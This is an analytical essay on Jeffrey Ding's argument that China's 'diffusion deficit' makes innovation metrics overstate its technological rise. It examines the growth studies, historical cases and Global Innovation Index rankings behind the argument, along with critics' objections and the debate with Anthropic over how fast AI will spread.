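# Jeffrey Ding's "diffusion deficit" argument about China's scientific and technological rise

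## What Ding argues, and which measures he argues against

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that China is much better at producing new technology than at spreading it through its own economy. He calls this gap a "diffusion deficit". Most accounts of China's scientific and technological rise rest on its research budgets, patents and scientific papers, all of which measure the production of new technology. Ding thinks economic growth depends far more on how widely firms use technology than on producing it. If he is right, those measures exaggerate both how far China has come and its chances of overtaking the United States.

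Ding came to the question through Chinese AI policy. He told a McKinsey podcast that he was studying for a master's degree in international relations at Oxford when the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group, started there and was looking for interns. His weekly newsletter, ChinAI, dates from those years and usually carries a full English translation of a Chinese article, government paper or blog post on AI. In 2018 the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre, published his report on China's AI strategy, *Deciphering China's AI Dream*. He earned his doctorate at Oxford and, according to GovAI's *Book Talk* (2024), held a postdoctoral fellowship at Stanford before joining George Washington University.

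Ding makes the argument most fully in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (2024), an article that the Review of International Political Economy first published online in 2023. He presented it to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, in February 2023, in testimony titled *China's Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies* (2023). That September he gave the Senate intelligence committee a version focused on AI, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (2023).

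His 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, explains why some great powers gained more than others from past industrial revolutions. On his *Research* page, Ding traces the difference to general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, that keep improving and are useful in most industries. Countries adopt such a technology faster and pull ahead when they have the right skill infrastructure, meaning education and training that give many engineers, and not only an elite, the skills the technology requires. The article addresses the narrower problem of how to measure a country's technological strength.

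### From invention to growth

Ding uses "innovation capacity" to mean a country's ability to be the first to introduce new products, processes or scientific advances. Diffusion capacity is its ability to spread new technology through its own economy, whoever invented it. He told the South China Morning Post in *China vs. USA* (2026) that people who study innovation look at Stanford and Tsinghua, or at OpenAI and DeepSeek. People who study diffusion, he said, ask whether breakthroughs made there reach small and medium-sized businesses in Qinghai, an inland Chinese province, or in Iowa, where Ding grew up.

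A country has a diffusion deficit when its innovation capacity is strong and its diffusion capacity is much weaker. The reverse is a diffusion surplus. Ding predicts that a rising power with a deficit is less likely to sustain its rise than an assessment based on innovation would suggest, and that one with a surplus is more likely to. ChinaTalk, a podcast and newsletter on China and technology, quotes both predictions from his article. His historical examples are the Soviet Union after the Second World War for the deficit and the United States of the late nineteenth century for the surplus. The argument implies that forecasters who relied on patents and papers have set their expectations for China too high, but not that China will stagnate.

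Ding acknowledged to the Commission that innovation and diffusion usually go together, because the country that pioneers a method has a head start in adopting it. Foreign inventions are also hard to absorb without tacit knowledge, the know-how that people acquire by working with a technology and seldom write down. If innovation and diffusion always went together, patents would be a good proxy for how widely a country uses technology.

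A country's ability to adopt technology can differ from its ability to invent it, because adoption also depends on factors that have little to do with invention. Ding lists openness to trade, human capital, and institutions that reward technology transfer. Latecomers sometimes adopt technology faster than pioneers, an effect the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron called the advantages of backwardness. Because knowledge crosses borders, even the richest economies have to absorb much that other countries developed first.

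An invention adds little to national output if it stays inside one laboratory or one leading firm. This is especially true of general-purpose technologies, which bring economic gains only after they have spread through many industries and other inventors have supplied the equipment that makes them practical. The path from a breakthrough to higher productivity is therefore long and uncertain, and an early lead in breakthroughs is a poor guide to who will benefit. From these premises Ding concludes that measures of invention mislead whenever there is a large gap between a country's capacity to invent technologies and its capacity to spread them, overrating countries with a diffusion deficit and underrating those with a surplus.

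Ding's logic holds, but a diffusion deficit alone cannot show which of two rivals makes better use of technology, because it compares a country's diffusion capacity with its own innovation capacity. China could have a deficit and still adopt new technology faster than the United States if its innovation capacity were stronger still. Ding therefore needs a separate comparison of Chinese and American diffusion capacity, and in the one he offers, China is well behind.

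Adoption follows invention by years or decades, so any country whose research has improved quickly will show a gap between the two for a while, even if its firms are about to catch up. A deficit measured in a single year may reflect a lasting weakness or a temporary lag, and only figures from several years can show which. Ding made a related point about education when he told the Commission it was too early to draw firm conclusions about efforts such as the university major in AI that China's education ministry approved in 2018.

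### Sorting the indicators

Ding uses a process-outcomes model to decide which statistics measure innovation capacity and which measure diffusion capacity. The model classes each indicator by its stage on the path from research to use. Inputs to research, chiefly spending on research and development (R&D), come first, followed by direct outputs such as patents and papers. Ding counts both as signs of innovation capacity. Usage rates, such as the share of firms that rent cloud computing, come much later. He counts these as signs of diffusion capacity, along with the links between research and industry through which new technology reaches firms.

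In both testimonies, Ding applied the split to the Global Innovation Index, the World Intellectual Property Organization's yearly country ranking, which is built from dozens of indicators. He counted the quality of a country's top three universities and the R&D spending of its top three firms as measures of innovation, and the extent of links between businesses and universities as a measure of diffusion. China ranks far higher on the innovation indicators than on the diffusion indicators.

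Links between universities and firms help technology to spread, but they do not measure its spread. Ding claims only that such indicators correlate strongly with a country's capacity to diffuse technology. A country with poor links might still spread technology by other routes, such as imported machinery or large manufacturers that train their suppliers. Usage rates measure adoption directly, so Ding's case is more open to challenge where it relies on links than where it relies on usage rates.

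Ding has a reason to expect that weak links between universities and firms hold China back. In an interview with Johanna Costigan, *US May Be Overstating China's Technological Prowess*, he described the Chinese government as a bottleneck. He said that much of China's research takes place in government institutes rather than in company-sponsored projects, and that American law makes it easier to turn university research into a start-up. He traced the problem to remnants of central planning. When Costigan asked why close ties between government and industry would not speed up diffusion, he answered, in effect, that new technology spreads through direct contact between universities and firms instead.

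According to the same interview, one reason analysts neglect diffusion is that data on it are harder to get. Governments and statistical agencies already track research funding, patents and publications. Adoption figures take more work to find, and reliable ones that cover many countries are scarce.

### What analysts usually count

In the article, Ding describes the debate over whether China will overtake the United States as centred overwhelmingly on the capacity to innovate, a focus he wants to correct. He told the Commission that analysts who warn of a Chinese challenge typically cite R&D spending, scientific publications and patents, and give little or no attention to diffusion. China does impressively on all three measures, so anyone who judges by them will expect its rise to continue. Ding doubts that it will, so he needs a different kind of evidence.

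For evidence about official Washington, Ding relied on word counts. He told the Commission that its own 2022 report to Congress used "innovation" 146 times and "diffusion" twice. Officials might more naturally write "adoption" than the academic word "diffusion", but another of Ding's counts partly answers this objection. In the Senate intelligence committee's 2022 report on protecting American innovation, he found "innovation" or "crown jewels" more than ten times, and neither "diffusion" nor "adoption" at all. However, a report on that subject would be expected to use the word "innovation". The counts are a fair illustration of what officials pay attention to, but they show little more.

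His other examples are better because they concern the evidence behind specific warnings. The National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created to advise on AI and defence, warned that China was poised to overtake the United States in producing advances in AI, citing shares of breakthrough papers and investment in start-ups. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, reported that China led the United States in 37 of 44 technologies. Ding told Costigan that all 44 assessments dealt with innovation, and that he doubted the result even as a measure of innovation.

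### Where the argument applies, and what Ding recommends

Ding limits the claim to economic competition, meaning a rising power's ability to exploit new technology and grow faster than its rivals over the long run. He told both the Commission and the Senate committee that measures of innovation may deserve priority for assessing prestige, control over global supply chains, or military power. For example, a country that alone can make an essential component has leverage over others even if its own factories modernise slowly. In an essay for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024), he narrowed the claim again, arguing that China is far less likely to sustain its rise than innovation measures suggest, at least to the extent that technological advance is a key source of growth. The argument does not cover growth that comes from adding capital and labour.

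Ding also applies his argument to military power, even though he allows that innovation measures may deserve priority there. He told both bodies that a wide gap can open between an army's first advanced system and the adoption of such systems throughout its branches. He went further with Costigan, criticising the Biden administration as too preoccupied with a lead in military AI innovation. Judging by the history of electricity, he expected AI's largest military effects to take decades and to come through logistics, intelligence, decryption and targeting. Given the exception he allows, extending the argument to military power needs separate support.

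Ding's argument also depends on how AI develops. Many people in American national security circles expect a sprint, in which the first country to build artificial general intelligence gains a permanent technological lead and a decisive military advantage. In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race*, Ding instead describes a "diffusion marathon" that lasts decades and has no clear finish line. The disagreement is more about the technology than about China. If AI spreads at the pace of earlier general-purpose technologies, a lead of some months in the best models makes little difference. But if one breakthrough could secure a lasting lead, innovation capacity would be the right thing to measure, and a diffusion deficit would matter much less.

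Ding gave the Commission and the Senate committee the same three recommendations. He asked them to keep calm about China's capabilities, since the American lead should endure and the status quo is sometimes a defensible policy. He asked Congress to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised it from 1972 to 1995, to provide more balanced comparisons. He also wanted the United States to invest in adoption through community colleges that train a broad AI workforce, and through applied technology centres and field services that help small businesses take up AI. He complained that Washington's usual answer is to raise R&D spending. He also told the senators that, by the same reasoning, fear of China racing ahead is not a good reason to hold back from regulating AI.

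Ding calls for calm because he worries about overreaction. He reminded Costigan of the Cold War "missile gap", a supposed Soviet lead that did not exist but fed an arms race. He said some officials probably agree that assessments of China run too high but find the exaggeration useful for getting policies passed, which he considers a dangerous habit. In 2024, writing for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, he urged the United States to worry less about being overtaken in foundational technologies and more about China as a "peaking power", one facing a long economic slowdown that may bring other risks. His later work emphasizes adoption within the United States. Most of the RAND paper describes a national strategy for AI diffusion, and he told the South China Morning Post that the Trump administration had done far more harm than good to America's long-run ability to spread AI, even though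 its AI action plan identifies slow adoption as the bottleneck.

Ding's call for calm is sound only if China really does spread technology poorly. His call for investment in adoption would make sense for the United States either way, and it would become more urgent if he turned out to be wrong about China.

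## Evidence from history and studies of economic growth

Ding cites three economic studies and two historical cases to support his claim that long-run growth depends more on adoption than on invention. The studies are good evidence that adoption matters a great deal, but much weaker evidence that it matters more than invention.

### Three growth studies

Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, studied how far the spread of technology explains the income gap between Western countries and the rest of the world. For each technology, they traced its use over time in each country as a curve, using measures such as the number of telephone lines relative to the size of the economy. The curves have much the same shape everywhere but sit in different positions. A curve that begins later means the technology arrived later. If the curve is still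 lower after adjusting for the late start, the country has a lower intensity of use, meaning it uses the technology less widely once it has arrived.

On average, technologies reached a country 42 years after their invention. Over two centuries, poorer countries closed much of the gap in arrival times, but their intensity of use fell further behind the West's. Comin and Mestieri put both trends into a growth model, which reproduced about three-quarters of the widening in the income gap between 1820 and 2000. Ding cites their finding that late arrival and low intensity of use each explained about half of the gap that opened in the nineteenth century, but their twentieth-century result supports his case more strongly. If intensity of use had stayed at pre-industrial levels, relative incomes in 2000 would have been almost the same as in 1820.

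Ding gives the sample as 15 technologies and 166 countries. Those figures match an earlier working paper, *An Intensive Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Mestieri 2010), whereas the later version covers 25 technologies and 139 countries. The difference does not affect his point. A bigger problem is that the study compares arrival times with intensity of use, which are both aspects of diffusion, and does not measure invention. Most of the non-Western countries invented few of these technologies. The results therefore show that adoption can explain very large differences in income, but not that it outweighs invention when two countries both do a great deal of research.

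Ding cites evidence from the United States against using patents as a measure of technology. Alexopoulos (2010), in *Read All About it!! What happens following a technology shock?*, compared patents and industrial research spending with her own measure, the number of new technology books published each year from 1955 to 1997. She estimated how much of the later variation in output and productivity came from unexpected changes in each series. Over nine years, computer books accounted for as much as 49 percent of the variation in output, compared with about 4 percent for patents or research spending. Patents explained less than 2.5 percent of the variation in any of her productivity measures. Research spending explained more of the variation in one of them, but only over longer horizons.

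These results are evidence against patents as a measure, but they are not evidence for diffusion. Alexopoulos argues that new books about a technology appear when it reaches the market, before most people have bought it. Publication of books about the Commodore 64, a popular home computer of the 1980s, peaked well before its sales did. Her successful measure, new books, is therefore arguably closer to what Ding calls innovation capacity than to diffusion.

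Patents may also matter more over longer periods. In *When Creativity Strikes*, Miranda-Agrippino, Hacioglu and Bluwstein used monthly patent applications to isolate news about future technology. They found that this news had no appreciable effect on productivity at first but significantly drove its long-run trend. Ding is concerned with long-run growth, so he most needs to rule out slow effects like this one.

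The third study, Maloney and Valencia Caicedo's *Engineering Growth* (2022), assembled figures on engineers' share of the workforce in each American county between 1870 and 1914. The 2017 version, which Ding cites, found that a one-standard-deviation increase in a county's share of engineers in 1880 was associated with 16 percent higher income today. Patenting contributed another 10 percent. A later version put the contribution of engineers at 10 percent too, so their advantage over patents disappeared.

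The study still supports Ding's argument in one respect, because counties with more engineers were also better at adopting technology in the decades between. But engineers invent as well as adopt. In a summary of *Engineering growth* for the World Bank, Maloney and Valencia Caicedo treated the density of engineers as a measure of "innovative capacity". Ding counts the same engineers as skill infrastructure, and it is impossible to tell from the figures alone which label is right.

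### Soviet steel and two rising powers

The Soviet Union pioneered continuous casting in steelmaking but failed to spread it. Continuous casting turns molten steel directly into slabs or bars. It saves energy and metal compared with the older process, in which steelmakers poured molten steel into moulds, let it harden into ingots, and then reheated the ingots to roll them into shape. The Soviet Union started using the method before Japan did, but by 1980, according to Ding, it accounted for 10.7 percent of Soviet steel and 59 percent of Japanese steel. A comparison based only on which country started first would have put the Soviet Union ahead.

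However, Japan adopted continuous casting exceptionally quickly, and American steelmakers also lagged well behind Japan's. The technique is useful in only one industry, while Ding's theory concerns technologies that are useful in most industries. The example shows that a country can invent a technology and still be slow to adopt it, but not that slow adoption held back the whole Soviet economy.

Ding relies on two national cases. One is the United States from 1860 to 1890, his example of a diffusion surplus. It trailed Europe in chemistry research but led in chemical engineering, the work of turning laboratory reactions into industrial processes. According to the account of his book in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), Germany had the star scientists, while American firms applied basic chemical processes across many industries. Ding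 gives even more weight to machine tools and interchangeable parts, which spread through American manufacturing in the same period. A forecaster in 1880 who counted scientific discoveries would have underrated the United States, which was about to become the world's largest industrial power.

The Soviet Union from 1950 to 1970 is the example of a diffusion deficit. In 1970 it spent 3.28 percent of its national product on research, a high share even by today's standards, but its industries were slow to adopt new methods. One common explanation is that the state rewarded factory managers for meeting output targets, so a manager who stopped production to install new equipment risked missing them. Soviet growth slowed in the 1970s and never recovered, so a forecast based on research spending would have been far too optimistic.

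Ding chose the American and Soviet cases because the gap between innovation and diffusion was unusually large in both. They show that such gaps occur and that measures of innovation can then be badly misleading, but not how often a gap predicts whether a country will rise or decline. Finding that out would require looking for countries that kept rising despite a diffusion deficit or faltered despite a surplus. Each case also has rival explanations. The United States had abundant land and resources, mass immigration and a huge internal market. The Soviet Union carried a heavy military burden, and central planning damaged its economy in many ways besides slowing the adoption of new technology.

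Ding's book adds evidence from Britain in the First Industrial Revolution, Japan in the late twentieth century, and a statistical comparison of software engineering skills and computer use across many countries. Japan is the most useful addition because it led the world in consumer electronics and other fast-growing industries but did not overtake the United States, where computers spread more widely through the economy. A theory that credits growth to dominance of new industries would have predicted that Japan would pull ahead.

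China may not closely resemble the Soviet Union, and Ding himself lists differences between them. China trades with the whole world and its private firms compete for customers, both of which should help technology spread. He sees remnants of central planning in Chinese research, but these are far less extensive than Soviet planning was. Even if the Soviet case is a sound example of a diffusion deficit, it is little help in estimating how large China's is or how long it will last.

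China's growth record is also hard to reconcile with the comparison. Ding's book attributes 78 percent of Chinese growth between 1978 and 2007 to total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. An economy that was bad at absorbing technology would struggle to grow this way for three decades. However, the period ends in 2007, and much of the gain probably came from dismantling central planning and copying methods that richer countries had already developed. Neither guarantees that China will quickly adopt technology that is new to everyone.

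### Objections to the book

David Kang, an international relations scholar at the University of Southern California, took that productivity figure as a sign that China may have more potential to catch up than other countries. He was writing in the roundtable by Drezner and colleagues, which the journal Asia Policy published in October 2025 with a reply from Ding. His main objection was that Japan was too small to match the American economy, whereas China has four times as many people as the United States and can equal total American output with a quarter of the income per head.

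Ding replied that he measures power by a combination of economic size and efficiency, not by population. A large population also requires the state to spend more on welfare and domestic security. By his measure, Japan was a serious challenger. In the early 1990s its income per head peaked at about 85 percent of the American level and its total output at 71 percent. China's total output is now about 65 percent of America's.

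The reply explains why Ding took Japan seriously, but it does not refute Kang's point. Kang's arithmetic is correct for total output, which pays for armies and research. On these figures, China's output per head is about 16 percent of the American level and would have to reach 25 percent for its economy to match the American one in size. China could do that while remaining much less efficient than the United States. A diffusion deficit could delay China or stop it short of that level, but the level is far lower than the one Japan needed to reach. Kang also blamed Japan's stagnation on complacency and a failure to reform, and Ding did not respond to that rival explanation.

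Daniel Drezner, of Tufts University, doubted that the theory could guide policy, because analysts can recognise a general-purpose technology in hindsight but cannot be sure in advance that AI, rather than green energy, is the next one. Ding answered that researchers have made progress on this problem. Sergio Petralia, for example, counts how many different classes of patent use the vocabulary of a given technology. Even a critic of patents can reasonably use them this way, since the method identifies which technologies are broadly useful, not which country is ahead. But it only improves guesses, and Ding conceded that nobody can forecast such technologies with perfect precision.

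Drezner also complained that the book leaves out politics. He argued that new technology creates winners and losers, and that few politicians will invest in a payoff that is decades away. Ding agreed that the politics need more study and suggested one difficulty, which is that diffusion benefits many people a little, while support for a single favoured industry creates a smaller group with more to gain. He thought decentralised education systems might respond better to changing demand for skills. On politicians' short horizons, he said his job was to find out how technology affects the rise of great powers, and politicians' job was to act on the answer. He added that they could at least avoid harmful steps, such as shutting out Chinese students who enlarge America's pool of AI engineers.

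Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, of the University of California, Irvine, thought Ding's book too vague about which institutions make skill infrastructure work. Unless analysts can identify those institutions beforehand, they argued, analysts risk calling a country's institutions good simply because technology spread there. Ding accepted that he had not specified the institutions. He said their form has changed, from evening lectures for British mechanics to university degrees in computer science, but they still serve to broaden engineering knowledge. That describes the past fairly, but nobody can yet say which of China's training programmes will do the same for AI.

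Wei and Solingen also argued that Ding concentrates on conditions inside each country and neglects its dependence on others. A country with plenty of engineers may still be unable to spread a technology if foreign governments control the equipment it needs. Ding's reply did not address this objection, although American controls on the chips that China uses for AI make it pressing.

### How fast AI will spread

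All of Ding's historical evidence comes from technologies that took decades to spread, and he expects AI to do the same. Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, expects a much faster pace. In *2028*, a policy paper published in May 2026, Anthropic predicted that transformative AI would arrive by 2028 and that a government with a new capability in targeting, finding software flaws or coordinating drone swarms could deploy it in "weeks, not years".

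The best argument for Anthropic's timetable is that AI is software. Electrification required power stations, wiring and redesigned factories, whereas an army can run a better model on computers it already has. Some uses need only a small expert team. With access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, Firefox's developers fixed more security flaws in one month than in all of 2025, and an attacker could use the same ability to break into systems. AI may also speed up its own development. History gives some support to a faster timetable. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) found that countries have adopted newer technologies sooner than older ones. In later data from Comin and Mestieri, the average adoption delay fell from 130 years for spinning machinery to 6 years for the internet.

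Ding answered Anthropic in his ChinAI newsletter article *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He returned to the example of electricity, which took decades to change armed forces because work had to be reorganised. To show how AI changes work, he described three engineers at OpenAI who built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up poor AI output, and their main job became designing the conditions in which AI agents worked. Ding expects similar changes to take far longer across a whole army or economy. He allowed that AI could differ from earlier technologies if it speeds up its own improvement, but thought organisations would still need time to adjust.

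Ding and Anthropic could both be right, because they are partly describing different events. Anthropic's "weeks" refer to the first use of a new capability, and Ding's decades to its spread through thousands of organisations. One team that can break into power grids may alter a military balance before most soldiers have used the technology, but national productivity will not rise much until ordinary firms change how they work. Comin and Mestieri's results fit this distinction, because newer technologies reached poor countries sooner, but the gap in how intensively rich and poor countries used them widened. Ding's argument is therefore stronger on economic growth, its main subject, than on cyberattacks.

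The pace of AI development is a reason to question Ding's historical comparison. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the length of task that models can complete, mostly in software, is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold in a year. Task length is the time a skilled person would need, and a model counts as able to complete a task if it succeeds half the time. This is a measure of capability, not adoption, so it does not refute Ding. His forecast that diffusion will take decades is reasonable given past cases, but no earlier general-purpose technology improved so quickly, and a model that can do a whole day's work unaided may require less reorganisation than one that needs constant supervision.

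The case for American export controls, which restrict China's access to the most advanced AI chips, also depends largely on how soon AI transforms national power. Anthropic wants the government to tighten the controls, and argues that doing so could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months in the best models. If the transformation comes by 2028, such a lead could be decisive, and China would have little time to develop its own chips. Ding thinks that if the main effects are ten or more years away, a lead of a year or two brings less benefit, and China has time to build an independent chip industry and reorganise its supply chains so that later controls no longer hurt it. He also warned that tighter controls would undermine cooperation with China on AI safety.

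Anthropic responded to the worry about an independent Chinese chip industry by saying that China was investing heavily in chips years before the controls began, with disappointing results. It cited an estimate that the Chinese technology company Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies and has a commercial interest in the controls, but the estimate is a serious reason to doubt that China will catch up soon. It provides little evidence about dates as distant as 2036, which are the ones that matter on Ding's timetable.

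Controls could still have a large effect over a decade because companies need chips to run AI for their customers as well as to train it, which Ding's comparison leaves out. If Chinese chipmakers remain far behind, a chip shortage would limit how widely Chinese firms can use AI, no matter how many engineers the country trains.

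## Evidence from international rankings of technology

Ding's main evidence about China today is a calculation based on the Global Innovation Index, in which the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) combines indicators into one score for each country. Ding separated the indicators to compare China's results on diffusion with its results on innovation.

### How Ding calculated the deficit

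Ding started with the 2020 edition. He used the process-outcomes model to sort its indicators into innovation capacity and diffusion capacity, and dropped those that did not clearly fit either group. The innovation indicators include top universities, corporate R&D spending, patents and scientific articles. The diffusion indicators include links between businesses and universities and the use of information and communications technology (ICT).

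WIPO publishes each country's world rank on every indicator. Ding averaged a country's ranks within each group of indicators, so a lower average is better. He did the same for China with the World Economic Forum's Global Competitiveness Index.

| Index | Country | Average rank, innovation | Average rank, diffusion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Innovation Index 2020 | China | 13.8 | 47.2 | 33.4 |
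| Global Innovation Index 2020 | United States | 11.9 | 26.9 | 15.0 |
| Global Competitiveness Index | China | about 15 | about 44 | about 29 |

China was almost level with the United States on innovation and about 20 places behind on diffusion. The diffusion deficit is the 33-place gap between China's average rankings on innovation and diffusion. The Global Competitiveness Index gives a similar result, but it is not fully independent because both indexes use the World Economic Forum's survey of business executives.

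Ding repeated the calculation for 2014 and 2017, and China's gap exceeded 30 places both times. A gap that stays this wide for six years looks more like a lasting weakness than a temporary lag. China's diffusion average improved by about 5 places over the period, but the American average improved by almost 10, so China fell further behind.

An improvement of almost 10 places is surprisingly large for a country that was already rich and heavily computerised in 2014. Some of it may come from changes in the index, as WIPO's *GII 2025 results* (2025) cautions that periodic refinements to the model affect comparisons over time. The persistence of China's gap is therefore better evidence than the exact number of places either country gained.

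### How much of the gap is peculiar to China

The United States also ranks lower on diffusion than on innovation, by 15 places, but Ding does not think it has a diffusion deficit. If a gap of that size is normal for a large country with strong research, only about 18 places of China's 33-place gap are specific to China.

One likely reason for the shared drop is size. A country with hundreds of millions of people is more likely to have three outstanding universities and three companies with enormous research budgets, even if its typical university or company is ordinary, but measures of ICT use depend on the whole population. Imports and foreign investment also tend to be smaller relative to the economy in large countries, where firms can find more of their suppliers and customers at home. An index built this way therefore tends to make large countries look better at innovation than at diffusion.

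According to the South China Morning Post, some internet users in China made a related complaint about the index after its 2025 edition ranked Switzerland first for the fifteenth year in a row. They doubted that Switzerland could really be the world's most innovative economy, and one suspected that the index was designed to suit the United States and other Western countries. Dividing by population or output is a sensible way to compare countries of different sizes, so the result is no reason to suspect bad faith. But Ding's two groups may not divide by size to the same extent, which could create part of the gap between them.

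Averages for India, Brazil and Indonesia would show how much of the drop comes from size, and averages for other middle-income countries would show how much comes from income. Income matters because poorer households and firms can afford less equipment. WIPO puts China's 2024 output per person at about $23,300, adjusted for prices, far below that of the rich countries that dominate the top of most rankings. The cause of the gap does not affect Ding's finding that China trails the United States on diffusion, but it does affect his forecast, because a gap that mostly reflects income should narrow as China grows richer.

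### What an average rank means

Ding illustrated the size of the gap by comparing China's two averages with other countries' places in the overall index, which is a different scale. An average of 13.8 would put China near Israel, which came 13th, and an average of 47.2 would put it near Russia, which came 47th.

Almost every country does badly on some indicators, so even the leaders have average ranks well below their overall position. The United States, for example, came third overall in 2020, although its average ranks were 11.9 on innovation and 26.9 on diffusion. A country that came 30th on every indicator would probably finish much higher than 30th overall, because most of its rivals would rank far lower on some indicators.

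China's results show that a country's overall rank can be much better than its average rank across indicators. WIPO's *China ranking in the Global Innovation Index 2024* (2024) lists China 11th overall, although its ranks on the 70 indicators with data average about 30. It came first on eight of them, including high-tech exports, and 103rd on the share of university students who come from abroad. An average rank of 47 on diffusion is therefore much better than 47th place. It should be compared with the American average of 26.9, which Ding calculated in the same way. That comparison still puts China well behind the United States, but not on a level with Russia.

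Ranks also don't show how far apart countries are. On access to ICT, China scored 89.6 out of 100 in 2024 but came 66th, because so many countries had scores close to the maximum. On use of ICT, it had a lower score, 84.6, but came 33rd. An average of ranks counts the first result as a serious weakness and the second as a moderate strength. The overall scores in WIPO's *Global Innovation Index 2025* (2025) are also unevenly spaced. Switzerland beat second-placed Sweden by 3.4 points, while Denmark in ninth place beat China in tenth by 0.3. A difference of 20 places may therefore reflect a large or small gap in scores, depending on how closely the countries are bunched. Averaging the scores instead of the ranks would be a better test of the deficit.

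### Newer figures

The main challenge from newer data came from The Economist, which reported in April 2025 that China ranked 32nd in the world for technological diffusion, 15 places higher than in 2020. If that is right, China closed much of the gap in a few years, and Ding's figures are out of date.

The Economist attributed the figure to WIPO but did not explain how it was calculated. WIPO does rank countries on a group of indicators called "knowledge diffusion", but China came 14th on it in 2024, not 32nd. That group also differs from Ding's concept because it consists mainly of exports and income from intellectual property, which reflect how well a country sells its technology abroad. The Economist most likely repeated Ding's calculation with the 2024 edition, since it took his 47 as its starting point. If so, 32 is also an average of ranks, and calling it 32nd place repeats the confusion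 between the two scales.

Any such average depends heavily on which indicators it includes. The table gives China's 2024 ranks on nine indicators that could reasonably count as signs of diffusion capacity.

| Indicator | China's rank in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Joint papers by public researchers and industry | 4 |
| University-industry collaboration on R&D (survey) | 8 |
| Software spending, share of output | 28 |
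| Use of ICT | 33 |
| Access to ICT | 66 |
| High-tech imports, share of trade | 8 |
| Imports of ICT services, share of trade | 72 |
| Joint ventures and strategic alliances, relative to output | 75 |
| Inflows of foreign investment, share of output | 84 |

The average of all nine indicators is 42, not far from Ding's figure for 2020. Without the last four, which concern trade, investment and business alliances, it is about 28. Either choice is defensible. Imports and foreign partners are important channels for technology, and Ding lists openness to trade among the causes of successful diffusion. But a country can also spread technology through domestic suppliers, and a low rank for foreign investment does not show that its firms use old equipment. The Economist's 32 lies between these two averages, so the choice of indicators alone could change China's average by about as much as the improvement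 The Economist reported.

Changes in the index may also have helped China. WIPO added joint papers by universities and industry to the index only in 2024, according to WIPO's *Universities in high-Income Economies Lead worldwide in Collaboration and Global Reach*, and China ranked fourth on that measure that year. China's rank on infrastructure, which includes ICT, also rose from 27th in WIPO's *Global Innovation Index 2023* (2023) to 5th a year later. A country cannot rebuild its networks, power supply and logistics that quickly, so new data or definitions must explain much of the jump.

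Even if 32 is the correct average rank for diffusion, China still has a deficit. Its 2024 ranks on seven clear measures of innovation average 11, which would leave a gap of about 21 places. The measures are its top universities, the R&D spending of its top firms, total R&D spending, domestic patents, international patents, scientific articles, and citations of those articles. The gap would be much smaller than China's 33 places in 2020, and only about 6 places larger than the American gap that year. The newer data therefore weaken the claim that China's deficit is unusually large more than the claim that it has a deficit.

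### Links between universities and firms

Ding uses links between universities and industry as a leading example of diffusion capacity, and argues that weak links hold China back. China's eighth place for collaboration between universities and industry appears to contradict him, but the rank comes from a survey. WIPO's *Appendix III* (2024) classes 63 of the index's 78 indicators as hard data and 10 as composites, and the other five are survey questions. Two of the five concern links between organisations. One covers collaboration on R&D, and the other covers the development of business clusters, on which China came first.

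Business executives answer these questions about their own countries, and an executive in Shenzhen may have a different idea of close collaboration from one in Boston. This weakness affects both Ding's 2020 figures and the newer ones, in which China does well, so neither he nor his critics can rely on one set and dismiss the other.

The figure for joint papers is more reliable because it comes from counting publications. About 7 percent of the Chinese publications counted had authors from both public research and industry, which ranked China fourth. But Ding told the Commission that in a similar count limited to AI, the United States produced more than twice as many papers with both academic and corporate authors as China did between 2015 and 2019. The two findings are compatible because one is a share of publications in all fields and the other is a total for a single field in earlier years.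 Together they suggest that Chinese universities and firms now collaborate more than Ding's account implies, but not that they have caught up with American ones in AI. Joint papers also come from firms that do research, so they provide little evidence about the small businesses that mostly buy technology from others.

The index has no Chinese figures for the share of firms that offer formal training or the share of workers in knowledge-intensive jobs. Both indicators would help to settle the matter because they are close to what Ding means by skill infrastructure, but an average of the remaining indicators leaves them out.

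The newest edition, WIPO's *Global Innovation Index 2026* (2026), covers 139 economies and again ranks the United States third. China came tenth for the second year in a row, as Yicai Global's *China Retains 10th Spot in WIPO Ranking of World's Most Innovative Economies* (2026) reported, up from 14th in 2020. The rise fits the view that China is getting stronger, but the overall rank combines innovation with diffusion, so it cannot show whether the balance between them has changed. A move of a few places is also within the margin of error, as WIPO estimated that China's true position in 2024 was between 6th and 12th.

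### The telecommunication index

The other international ranking Ding cites is the ICT Development Index of the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for communications technology. The index combines measures of access to ICT and its use. Ding told the Commission that China ranked 83rd, 67 places behind the United States, a far wider gap than the 20 places in his main calculation.

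Ding took the ranking from the Union's 2017 report, and his September 2024 essay for the Foreign Policy Research Institute still gave China's rank as 83rd, in the present tense. By then the figure was seven years old, and Chinese networks had grown quickly. According to WIPO, fixed broadband subscriptions in China grew by an average of 12.4 percent a year between 2012 and 2022, more than tripling to 41 for every 100 people. China's 2024 ranks in the Global Innovation Index, 66th for access to ICT and 33rd for use, also point to a stronger position. The two indexes use different methods and cover different countries, so the difference in rank is not an exact measure of China's progress.

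The telecommunication index mostly counts phone and internet connections among the general population, while Ding's argument is about how firms produce goods and services. Fast home internet does not make a factory more efficient, and a modern factory can operate in a region where many older people are offline. Ding accepts that China has spread some consumer technology very successfully, particularly mobile payments. The 2017 rank is reasonable evidence that much of China's population was then poorly connected by international standards, but it is weak evidence about Chinese firms and too old to describe China in 2026.

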